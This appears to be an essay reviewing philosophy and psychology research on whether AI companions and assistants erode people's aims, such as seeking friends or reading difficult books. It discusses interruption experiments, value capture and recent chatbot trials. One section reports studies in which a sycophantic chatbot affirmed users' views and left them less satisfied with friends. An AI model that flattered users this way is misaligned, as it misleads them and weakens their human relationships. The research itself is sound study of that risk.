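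Ji proposes three remedies. AI systems should state that no prediction can settle what a future will be worth to the person who lives it. They should also take account of how much room for error someone has, since a poor student with nobody else to ask may treat one recommendation as the only option. And when a recommended path fails, institutions should help people return to the alternatives they gave up. Ji is right that a mistake harms such a student more, but she may also have the most to gain from AI advice, because richer students already have people to advise them.

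### Vain, borrowed and abandoned aspirations

People don't always aspire to things worth having. Many young Americans say they would like to be online influencers, and Lang concedes that a personal adviser might make some of them vainer. Lang mainly replies that an adviser that keeps asking hard questions should weaken bad values more often than it strengthens them, and that people give up a value more decisively once they have tried it and been disappointed. This prediction is hopeful both about how users will respond and about whether anyone will want to sell such an adviser.

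Other aspirations are borrowed. Thomason wonders whether she really wants to be a healthy person who desires kale instead of doughnuts, or only likes how that would look. Callard can reply that nearly all aspirations start out borrowed, and that Jane's embarrassing motives don't disqualify her as long as she goes on to hear something in the music for herself. That seems right, but it means that early on, neither Jane nor anyone else may be able to tell whether the aspiration is hers.

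The adviser might be the source of an aspiration. People tend to give machines too much authority, and Lang accepts that a user might believe a false description of himself and then grow into it. Lang wants the adviser to influence people lightly by default, and notes that advertisers and friends already influence us. But most people hear from several friends who disagree with one another. Lang agrees that isolated and impressionable users would be at greater risk. These users might also have no one but the adviser to listen to.

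People also abandon aspirations for good reasons. If Jane can learn what music is worth to her only by listening, she may learn that it isn't worth much. After a year of concerts, she would know what she was giving up. But if she gives up after reading the page on Beethoven, she has learned a good deal about his reputation and very little about whether she could love the quartets. An assistant that urged her to persevere in both cases would treat her discovery in the first case as a failure. Telling the two cases apart afterwards requires an account of when a changed preference is a loss.

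### Whether aspiration is anything special

Katsafanas doubts that explaining aspiration requires a new kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to love it. He ran because he liked being outside and clearing his mind, and as running got easier he found other things to enjoy in it, until he loved it for its own sake. Ordinary reasons explain why he ran at each stage, and only their balance changed. Callard holds that Jane's present desire for music can explain only why she tries to satisfy it, not why she tries to deepen it. Katsafanas answers that nobody acts on one desire alone, so Jane's other desires can explain why she tries to deepen this one.

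Katsafanas also holds that it is ordinary for two motives to combine into one. An athlete who wants both to win and to face real opposition has a single reason to seek out strong but beatable opponents. It is also common, on his view, to understand one's goals imperfectly. Jane can say that music seems valuable and that people she respects love it, which is an intelligible reason to take a class.

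Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants hardly seem to want what they are pursuing, and that Callard stresses their ignorance while giving too little weight to what they already know. A would-be doctor has probably looked after a sick friend or put a plaster on a sibling's knee, and this experience of caring for people motivates her. Wolfson thinks such partial acquaintance explains the case without proleptic reasons.

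These criticisms seem strong to me as criticisms of Callard's theory.

They don't remove the worry about substitutes, which requires only that people half understand some of their aims and pursue them partly for other reasons. Katsafanas's running was such an aim. In the early days he wanted to stop at every moment, and he might have quit before he came to love running if something easier had cleared his mind just as well. Wolfson's account suggests that a substitute would do the most harm when it replaces someone's first experience of the thing itself. If that experience is what makes people want more, Jane loses most when she reads about the quartets and never plays them.

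## How a substitute could weaken an aim

Ben could stay in with his chatbot every evening and still want friends as much as ever. Suppose an evening with a friend is worth 10 to him, in invented units, but takes 6 in effort, because he has to arrange it, cross the city and get through an awkward first ten minutes. Its net value is 4. An evening with the chatbot is worth only 5 but takes 0.5 in effort, for a net value of 4.5, so he picks the chatbot. He still values the friend's company twice as highly, but now he has an easier option. Without the chatbot, he would go out, because the alternative would be an evening alone, worth 0.

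### When the old choice does not come back

Seeing people gets harder without practice, though. Suppose the effort of an evening out rises by 0.5 for each week Ben stays in, because he has less to talk about and feels more nervous about calling. Each evening out lowers it by 0.5, until it is back at 6.

| Weeks of staying in | Effort of seeing a friend | What is left of the 10 | If the chatbot disappeared |
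|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | He goes out |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | He goes out |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | He could go either way |
| 10 | 11 | −1 | He stays in alone |

If Ben lost the chatbot after four weeks, he would go out again, and four evenings with friends would bring the effort back down to 6. If he lost it after ten weeks, he would stay at home with neither the chatbot nor his friends, even though a friend's company is still worth 10 to him. He would then need somebody to make the first few evenings easier. If an old colleague came to fetch him, and this reduced the effort by 2, he would go, and after three such evenings he would go by himself.

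Suppose instead that the effort stays at 6 but Ben's preference changes, and a friend's company is now worth only 3 to him. The colleague's lift no longer gets him out of the house, and practice won't help. To tell the two cases apart, we could make both options equally easy, say by having the friend already in the next room. Ben would then pick the friend, at 10 against 5, if he were only out of practice, but the chatbot, at 5 against 3, if his preference had changed.

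Taking a substitute away doesn't fully test whether someone's tastes have changed. If Ana loses her summaries and still doesn't return to hard books, she may have stopped liking them, or she may find them harder than she used to. Either could count as erosion, because erosion includes a lasting fall in how much a person pursues an aim, but the remedies differ.

Choosing can also change what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people who had picked one of two things came to value it more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Jane, who hardly knows yet what she would be giving up, is therefore more at risk than someone who has had close friends for years. The paper also divides preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to values. Ben could go on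 sincerely saying in surveys that friendship matters enormously to him, yet never feel like seeing anyone that evening.

Using a substitute could lead people to pursue the aim less in at least five ways. Several may operate at once, but each should produce an effect that the others don't.

### Relief removes the drive

People go out partly because loneliness is unpleasant. Ben comes home lonely at six and talks to the chatbot for an hour. At half past seven, when he would have to leave for the climbing club, he feels fine. Kurt Lewin notes in *Field Theory in Social Science* that hungrier people are usually satisfied with poorer food. Conversely, a man who has just had some company can be choosier about a room full of strangers.

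By the next evening Ben is lonely again. Relief can explain a year of missed evenings if he gets it from the chatbot every day, but it can't explain a change that would continue without the chatbot. Ana may be worse off in this respect, because her curiosity about one particular book may not return by itself as loneliness does.

Researchers could isolate the effect of relief by inviting some people to a social event just after they talk to a chatbot and others a day later. If relief is the only mechanism, people invited right after the conversation will accept less often than people who never used a chatbot, but those invited a day later will accept just as often. The other mechanisms would all still have some effect the next day.

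### Experiments on interrupted tasks

Lewin, who worked in Berlin in the 1920s, thought that intending to do something creates a kind of tension, which lasts until the person has done it. *Task interruption* (Van Bergen, 1968) repeats a story about a waiter who knew exactly what Lewin's table owed, but could no longer remember the amount when Lewin called him back some time after paying. On this theory, people interrupted by an experimenter halfway through a task should go back to it when they can, unless something else has released the tension first.

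Lewin's student Käthe Lissner interrupted people in the middle of a task, gave them another to finish, and watched whether they returned to the first. Nowlis reports in *The Influence of Success and Failure on the Resumption of an Interrupted Task* that when the two tasks seemed separate, 85% returned, and most of them finished the first task. When the tasks seemed connected, 43% returned, and none of them finished it. They did something else with the materials or only thought about the task.

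Lissner also found that a harder second task was a better substitute. If the same were true of books, a summary that takes five minutes to read would be a weak substitute for a book that takes a month. Another student, Wera Mahler, compared second activities that people did with ones they only talked or thought about, and found that the more real activities worked better as substitutes.

In Nowlis's own experiment, at Yale around 1940, each man had to work eight small balls into the cogs of a wheel, alternating black and white. After the sixth ball, the experimenter asked him for a quick favour, then gave him a jigsaw puzzle. When he had finished the puzzle, she said "Just a second, please" and wrote busily for two minutes while watching whether he picked up the wheel.

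Fourteen of 20 men who had done an unrelated errand instead of the jigsaw went back to the wheel, while only five of 20 who had done the jigsaw went back and finished it. Three more started the wheel again without finishing, and when Nowlis asked the rest to choose one of the two puzzles to do again, seven chose the wheel. So the jigsaw seems to have stopped many men from going back on their own, but not to have removed their interest in the wheel. Similarly, Ben might stay in every evening and still say yes if somebody asked him out.

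The tendency to resume interrupted tasks is well supported. Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined 21 publications and found that people resumed interrupted tasks 67% of the time, with individual publications ranging from 36% to 100%. They compare the average with a chance rate of 50%, but it isn't clear why someone with a puzzle in front of them would resume it half the time by chance. Nowlis's comparison with men who had run an errand is more informative. The review also cites work by Lissner and by Mary Henle in which people were less likely to resume a task the more the alternative resembled it.

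The evidence for Lewin's explanation is weaker. If tension drives people back to unfinished tasks, it should also keep those tasks in their minds, and his student Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remembered interrupted tasks much better than completed ones. But Ghibellini and Meier found no such advantage across 38 publications. *The Interruption of Tasks* (Prentice, 1944) had already discussed children who tended to resume interrupted puzzles but were better at remembering the ones they had completed.

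These experiments support the claim that one activity can reduce the urge to return to another, especially when the two are alike. If so, a chatbot that converses like a friend should be a stronger substitute for friends than television is. But the experimenters measured that urge within minutes, in people working on puzzles they had first seen that day, and the desire for friends is much older and more persistent.

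### Favourite programmes, announced plans and daydreams

Later psychologists studied substitutes for company, which people care about more than puzzles. In *Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009), people reported turning to favourite television programmes when they felt lonely, and feeling less lonely while they watched. In one experiment, thinking about a favourite programme protected people's mood and self-esteem after a reminder of trouble in a close relationship. *Social Snacking and Shielding* (Gardner, Pickett and Knowles, 2005) describes photographs of friends and family as a "snack" that tides people over until they can get proper company.

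This research is about how people feel, and relief is only half of the mechanism. We would also need to know whether the people who felt better then made fewer plans to see anyone, because looking at a photograph of a friend may well lead someone to call that friend.

In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) measured what people did after forming intentions connected with who they wanted to become, such as reading law periodicals regularly in order to become a lawyer. People whose intention was noticed by someone else did less about it than people whose intention went unnoticed, both over a week of ordinary life and when given a chance to act in the laboratory. The paper reports this effect only in people who were strongly committed to the identity. A fourth experiment suggested that the effect occurred because having an intention noticed gave people a premature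 sense of already being that kind of person.

Chatbots readily praise people for stating this kind of intention. Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that he has decided to become more sociable, and it replies that this is a brave and wonderful step. He may feel more sociable already. The audience in the experiments was human, so it is an open question whether praise from a chatbot has the same effect.

Merely imagining success can also reduce effort. In four experiments reported in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011), people who pictured a wished-for future going well showed less energy afterwards than people who questioned the future they wanted or imagined something negative or neutral. In one experiment, this lower energy helped explain why they got less done over the following week. Energy fell more when the fantasy concerned a more pressing need,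 as one would expect if the fantasy partly satisfied that need.

I put less weight on the work on announced plans and daydreams than on the resumption studies, because it has no comparable replication record. But it suggests another source of relief. Ben's chatbot might weaken his wish for friends by making him feel he is on his way to having some, as well as by keeping him company.

### Experience raises belief in the substitute

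Before Ben tried the chatbot, he expected talking to a machine to be a bit sad, worth perhaps 2, so he went out instead. Then one rainy evening he tried it, found it was worth 5, and began choosing it over going out. Each pleasant conversation makes him more confident that the next will be pleasant too.

He is right about the chatbot and tests that belief every night, but he has stopped collecting evidence about people. Suppose one dull party has left him thinking that an evening with a friend is worth 7, when it would be worth 10. If he went out regularly, he would soon discover his error, but at 7 minus 6 he has no reason to go, so the error can last for years.

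*Field Theory in Social Science* distinguishes how strongly something attracts a person from how well it satisfies the need once they have it. Lewin points out that a child must make important decisions, such as what work to go into, mostly based on attraction. People pursuing an aim are in the same position, and they get to know the easier option first.

If a mistaken belief has weakened the aim, people will underestimate how much they would enjoy company, even though they still enjoy it as much as ever. Researchers could test this by asking Ben how much he expects to enjoy an evening with a friend, then asking him afterwards how much he enjoyed it. A low prediction followed by a high rating would suggest that his belief is responsible, and a few such evenings should correct it. If the second rating is also low, something other than his belief has changed.

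### The real thing suffers by comparison

Ben does eventually go climbing. Halfway through his story about work, his climbing partner glances at her phone and then talks about her own week. A year ago he wouldn't have noticed. Now he is used to an AI assistant that replies at once, remembers his manager's name and never talks about a week of its own, and he finds her a little rude. She is behaving as people always have, but he has come to expect more from a listener, so an evening that was worth 10 to him is now worth 7.

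*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who fell for a chatbot character without meaning to. The blogger said the AI never got tired or replied more slowly, and came to enjoy talking to it more than to 99% of people. One person's story can't establish a mechanism, and the blogger may already have found most people tiresome.

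This mechanism would worsen both the experience and Ben's expectations of it. He should become less satisfied with how people do things the chatbot does well, such as responding patiently and quickly, but not with how they do things it can't, such as holding his rope. An experiment could test this by giving some people an attentive chatbot and others a curt one for a month, then having everyone spend an hour with the same trained actor. If comparison matters, people who had the attentive chatbot will rate the actor lower as a listener than the others do, but no lower as a climber. Some experiments with chatbots have come close to this design.

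### Skill and tolerance for effort decline

In the table above, seeing a friend took Ben more effort because he was out of practice. He may have lost some skill, such as knowing when to ask a question or how to leave a conversation gracefully. He may also have lost some tolerance, so that a silence he would once have sat through now makes him want to go home. Ana could lose the ability to keep a long argument in her head, or only the willingness to read a page three times.

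A bad attempt can then discourage the next one. Lewin describes experiments by Sara Fajans in which children tried to get something that was out of reach. Each failure made the obstacle more off-putting. A child would leave, come back when the goal's pull was again stronger than the wish to avoid the obstacle, and usually make a shorter attempt. Eventually the child gave up for good. If Ben's first evening back at the club goes badly because he is rusty, he may wait longer before the second and leave earlier.

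A loss of skill is easier to identify because other people can observe it. If Ben has lost skill, strangers who talk to him for ten minutes, knowing nothing about his evenings, should find him harder to talk to than they would have a year earlier. If he has lost tolerance, he should leave sooner when a conversation becomes awkward. In either case, he should enjoy himself as much as ever once somebody else has done the hard part, and he should improve with practice. Ana could be tested on a new chapter without an assistant, as some of the experiments on study have done with their participants.

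### A simpler standard replaces the original one

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a relative of Nguyen's who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to museums, operas and slow dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera, because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. Nguyen, a philosopher, guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than operas and dinners.

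Nguyen calls this process "value capture." A person starts with rich, subtle values, enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and comes to reason mainly with that version. Other examples of simplified values include citation rates, grade averages and likes on social media. People adopt the simplified version because it is so clear. Ana can tell herself and her reading group exactly how many books she finished this year, but it is much harder for her to say how well she understood them.

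In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen adds that the values may still be "in the process of developing". Jane is vulnerable because she has no firm idea yet of what loving music would be like. She could come to define it as being able to explain why the late quartets matter. Ben could come to think of a friend as anyone who asks about his day.

An assistant can weaken an aim by offering a clear stopping point, such as the end of a summary, where the original aim had none. This can happen without any numbers, though some apps do count consecutive days of use. But simple standards can also help. A new runner who counts kilometres may keep going long enough to discover that she likes running.

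An older experiment shows how one goal might displace another. Ghibellini and Meier describe a study in which McGraw and Fiala interrupted people working on a jigsaw. Those who knew beforehand that they would be paid for taking part were less likely to return to the puzzle, and the experimenters concluded that earning the money had replaced finishing it as the goal. The study had only 40 participants, so its evidence is suggestive at best.

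People whose standard has changed may work as hard as before. John and Shelley walked a great deal, and Ana might read summaries for hours. A choice in which the two standards conflict can reveal the change. For example, Ana could be asked to choose between spending an evening on one difficult chapter, which adds nothing to her total, and spending it on six summaries. She could also be asked whether she has understood the book. She will say yes if she now judges by the simpler standard, but no if she has only lost her curiosity or stamina.

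### When a taste increases the appetite

A summary can also make Ana want to read the book more. She may learn from it that chapter nine overturns everything in chapter two and want to see how. Or her curiosity may stay the same, but she may feel more confident that she can manage the rest because she now knows what the author is arguing about.

A small gain in confidence may be enough for Ben to choose his friend over the chatbot. In his original numbers, an evening out with the friend scored 4 and the chatbot scored 4.5. If rehearsing with the chatbot lowers the effort of an evening out from 6 to 5, the evening out scores 5, and each one he goes on then keeps him in practice. The same chatbot could therefore lead him to stay in or to go out, depending on how he spends the hour with it.

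Nowlis's experiment gives only weak support to this more hopeful view. When she warmly praised men for their jigsaw, 15 out of 20 went back and finished the wheel, compared with five when she made no comment. She suggested that success at one task strengthened the motivation for the other. But 14 out of 20 had returned after an unrelated errand, so the praise did little more than cancel the jigsaw's effect as a substitute. Ghibellini and Meier's review describes better evidence from an experiment by Reeve and colleagues with competitive puzzles. People who were allowed to beat their opponent were more likely to resume an interrupted puzzle and spent longer on it.

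Whether people accept a substitute may also depend on how they see the task. The same review describes experiments by Liberman and colleagues in which people either gained points for finishing a task or lost points for failing to. Those who stood to lose points were more inclined to return to the original task than to take up a substitute. Ben might be harder to distract if he saw an evening in as letting a friendship slip away than if he saw the club as a nice extra.

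To show that a taste increases the appetite, researchers would need to find that people who got the taste pursued the aim more than people who got nothing. They could then separate appetite from confidence by looking at who benefits. If a book summary works by raising confidence, it should mainly help readers who doubted they could finish the book, and praise for an unrelated success might help them as much. If it works by increasing appetite, even readers who never doubted they could finish should become keener to read that particular book.

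## Whether talking to AI changes whom people want to talk to

If Ben's evenings with the chatbot are changing what he wants, he should become keener to take his troubles to an AI and less keen to take them to people. In two sets of experiments published in 2026, researchers randomly assigned each person a kind of conversation and looked for this change.

### Five minutes with a listener

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their choice, and told them which it was. Each pair texted for five minutes. The AI was ChatGPT in the first experiment and Claude in the second, and it had the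 same instructions as the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic throughout.

Nearly two-thirds of the 944 people in the combined analysis had asked for the AI. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive but much more judgemental.

After the conversation, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had first asked for an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that one experience makes the same choice more likely next time.

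Most of the gap between these two percentages came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. Of the 529 people who got the AI, 67.7% had originally asked for one, and the share choosing AI rose by only 2.4 points after the conversation. Of the 415 who got a human, 62.2% had originally asked for the AI, and that share fell by 16.7 points. The comparison is rough because the human option changed from "another participant" in the first question to "a human stranger" in the second, and because no group went without a conversation.

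Participants' ratings help explain the shift. After talking to a stranger, people rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgemental on a seven-point scale than they had expected, but no more supportive. Those who had asked for a human rated the support 0.69 points below their expectations. After talking to the AI, people rated it 1.07 points more supportive and 0.52 points less judgemental than they had expected.

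Both changes fit the mechanism in which trying something raises a person's belief in it. By staying in, Ben also misses a benefit that participants got in the human half of the experiment. Many had avoided strangers partly because they feared judgement, and talking to one for five minutes reduced that fear.

The choice was between an AI and a stranger, though, and the strangers wrote only about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. Ben's friends, unlike the strangers, know his history and would still be around next week. The researchers also asked about next time just minutes after the conversation, when it was still fresh in people's minds.

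### A month of daily conversation

To see whether such shifts last longer, Shi and colleagues used a trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The personal group received a daily prompt, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group discussed topics such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the open-ended group talked about whatever they liked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the trial's results on loneliness and dependence.

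On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or "no preference", and could tick more than one.

| Daily topic | Chose AI, first day → last day | Chose a human, first day → last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
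| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

We can't tell from the bottom row whether the conversations caused the change. Everybody in the trial used the chatbot, so anything else that happened that month could have affected the answers. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as possible reasons for other changes they saw over the four weeks.

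But holidays would have affected all three groups, and the non-personal group hardly changed. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the difference between the groups is much better evidence of an effect than the change over time. After subtracting the non-personal group's change, the personal group shifted 12.8 points towards AI and 8.8 points away from humans, while the open-ended group shifted 10.7 points towards AI and 3.9 away from humans. After adjusting for people's initial preferences, Shi and colleagues found a statistically significant shift towards AI in both groups, but a significant shift away from humans only in the personal group.

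The groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If each group had about 330 people, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out if they had to do it every day. Adjusting for initial preferences helps, but it can't show how the people who left would have changed.

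A drop in the human column is also ambiguous, because someone who switched from "human" on the first day to "no preference" on the last would lower the count even if they would still happily call a friend. About 72% of the personal group still chose a human at the end.

The open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use. Fewer than one in ten of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's. This fits an argument in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) that people often come to rely on AI for support without seeking it. For example, a worker who wants help with a tense email may end up venting about the colleague it is addressed to and find the reply comforting. The paper also calls path dependence a feature of "ordinary exposure" to AI, which seems too strong because the non-personal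 group's preference barely changed after a month of daily exposure.

Shi and colleagues also examined which features of the conversations were associated with a change in preference. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end, and those who received more empathetic replies were less likely to choose a human. But the researchers did not assign these features at random. A person who was already warming to the chatbot would probably have told it more, and so received more sympathy.

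### A chatbot that agrees

Ibrahim and colleagues did vary one of these features at random. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in total. In four of the studies, participants talked to versions of the same model that had different instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and in two of the studies a challenging version gave counterarguments.

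In the first study, participants valued emotional support and validation far more from somebody close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second study, people who discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic version of the chatbot rated it higher than the neutral version on emotional support and validation, and about the same on information. So sycophancy made the chatbot better at the things people mainly want from friends.

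In the third study, 592 people named somebody they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots, and then imagined raising it with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed the situation enough, as we would expect if relief removes the drive to talk to somebody else. They also expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand. One conversation is too short for anybody to lose social skills, so they were probably comparing that person with a chatbot that had just agreed with everything. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations.

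In the fourth study, the three-week trial, people who had a chatbot held 12 conversations with it. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Every group remained more inclined to ask people close to them for advice than to ask the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted. A gradual loss of skill would have made it grow, so an early change in what people believed about the chatbot seems a better explanation.

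The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social life, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but it spent no less time with other people. This pattern fits the mechanism in which the real thing seems worse by comparison, as Ben's climbing partner did.

People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers tested whether a chatbot that takes your side in a quarrel makes you think worse of the other person. They found no increase in blame after one conversation.

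The drop in satisfaction was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. It is also uncertain which chatbot produced the difference. Language models tend to be agreeable, so the researchers made the neutral version by adding a second step that removed any validating language. A chatbot that never says anything encouraging might make friends seem warmer than usual. A comparison with the group that had no chatbot could have settled this, but its members filled in only the first and last surveys and so gave no weekly answers.

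In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it had given the most useful advice. The result suggests that many people who try several chatbots would settle on the kind that was associated with lower satisfaction with their friends in the three-week trial, though it can't show that anyone's preferences had changed.

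### Whether people had simply underrated the AI

This may be less worrying than it sounds. Perhaps people expected little from an AI listener, found that it was good, and sensibly changed their plans. Similarly, someone who thinks they dislike Ethiopian food, tries it, and starts going to Ethiopian restaurants has learned that they like it, and we wouldn't say the first meal damaged their love of Italian food.

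Much of the evidence fits this reading. In *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, participants chose to receive empathy from a human in about 60% of trials, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human but got the AI ended up finding it as supportive as people who had asked for the AI had expected. In the 28-day trial, people who spent a month discussing the history of technology hardly changed their preferences, which also fits, because those discussions would teach them very little about whether a chatbot is good to confide in.

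Participants who wanted a human but got the AI found it about as empathetic and enjoyable as other participants found the strangers, and somewhat more satisfying. The AI got clearly better ratings than the strangers only from people who had asked for it. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the AI's messages and found them equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for the AI, so the difference lay in how people received them. Finding a chatbot as good as a stranger for five minutes gives people a reason to use one when no friend is available, but much less reason to stop confiding in friends.

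The fall in the share choosing humans is harder to explain as learning than the rise in the share choosing AI, because participants in the month-long trial could have ticked both. If they found the chatbot better than expected, that was a reason to add it, but it taught them nothing bad about people. Some may have thought the question asked for their favourite, in which case dropping humans makes sense. The published figures don't distinguish these cases.

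The sycophancy results are the hardest to explain under the innocent reading. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed people's views because it was instructed to, so their feeling of being understood was poor evidence that it had understood them. Participants also became less satisfied with their friends and relatives, though they had learned nothing new about them.

Participants may have only now noticed that those friends had always been mediocre listeners. We could test this by asking them again a few months after they stopped using the chatbot. If their friends only seemed worse by comparison, that impression should fade as participants get used to ordinary listeners again, whereas a real discovery should last. Neither trial followed people after the conversations ended.

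Even when the innocent reading is right, it doesn't fully resolve the worry about Ben, because he has learned something true about the chatbot but nothing about friendship.

### What people do, and what happens without the AI

People who say they would prefer to talk to an AI also may not do so. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences and did not track whom people turned to in daily life. Ibrahim and colleagues did ask about time spent with others, but only over three weeks.

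Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI for longer, surveying 439 people twice, an average of 12 months apart. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey tended to use them more for companionship at the second, as path dependence would predict. People who made heavier social use of chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured chatbot use and in-person time at the same point, so either could have led to the other.

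Taking the AI away is a more direct way to tell whether people's preferences have changed or AI is merely convenient. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the services.

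The people who gave up AI for a fortnight reported more in-person contact than the one-day group, and the difference in daily interactions grew over the fortnight. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking the chatbot. This suggests that AI had been the easier option and that people were still willing to turn to each other. We would also expect the difference to widen if contact gets easier with practice, as it did in Ben's invented numbers. Still, when the researchers asked the fortnight group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described little or no change.

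Most of these participants resembled Ana more than Ben, since 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. They lost a source of help, and asking a colleague for help is easier than finding a friend. They had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone who had come to prefer a chatbot's company might well have refused. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), which makes the comparison less reliable.

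The researchers contacted participants again two weeks after the fortnight ended, when everybody could use AI again. Those who had gone without it for longer were still less lonely than the others. They also said they were using AI less, although there was no clear difference in the usage records that some of them shared. The researchers didn't ask in the follow-up how many people participants were seeing, so we don't know whether they had gone back to asking the chatbot for things like recipes.

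## Whether companion chatbots meet the need for company

If an evening with the chatbot gives Ben what an evening with friends would, he has good reason to prefer it. The experiment in which people gave up AI can't show whether the chatbot does this, because most participants had used ChatGPT for work.

Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have less connection with others than they want. A chatbot could make a lonely person feel better for an evening, or it could make them less lonely in general, so that they also feel better on days when they haven't talked to it. Friends can do both, since knowing they are there helps even between conversations.

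### Relief on the day

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable experiments. In one of them, online workers spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a stranger. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing, and YouTube made no significant difference. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each, partly because the researchers excluded the half of recruits who failed a question about what they had been asked. The results held when these people were included.

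A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why the chatbot reduced loneliness. The researchers gave the same language model three sets of instructions. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1. A program that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion didn't lower it at all. The companion did better mainly because people felt heard.

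De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the relief would last by having 314 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell from an average of 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it, but most of the relief had gone by the next day. The people without a chatbot scored 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five, so the chatbot users seem to have begun each conversation about as lonely as they were. The researchers describe the effect as a reduction in "momentary feelings of loneliness", according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

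### Weeks of assigned conversation

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether daily relief reduces loneliness over time. They randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to spend two weeks texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around nine per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

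Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students felt less negative after talking to it than after writing in the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that students who talked to Sam missed the chance to give support in return, because they were more likely to return a person's care than Sam's. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how much support people gave. Students paired with another student might also meet that person on campus, so they may have started a friendship during the two weeks of messaging.

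When the study ended, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue. This is evidence against the fear that people will use a chatbot more as it helps them less, at least for students who have other people around them.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who used the companion app Replika with people who played word games such as Wordle, each for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes belonging to a community and enjoying time with others. Only 155 people finished, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

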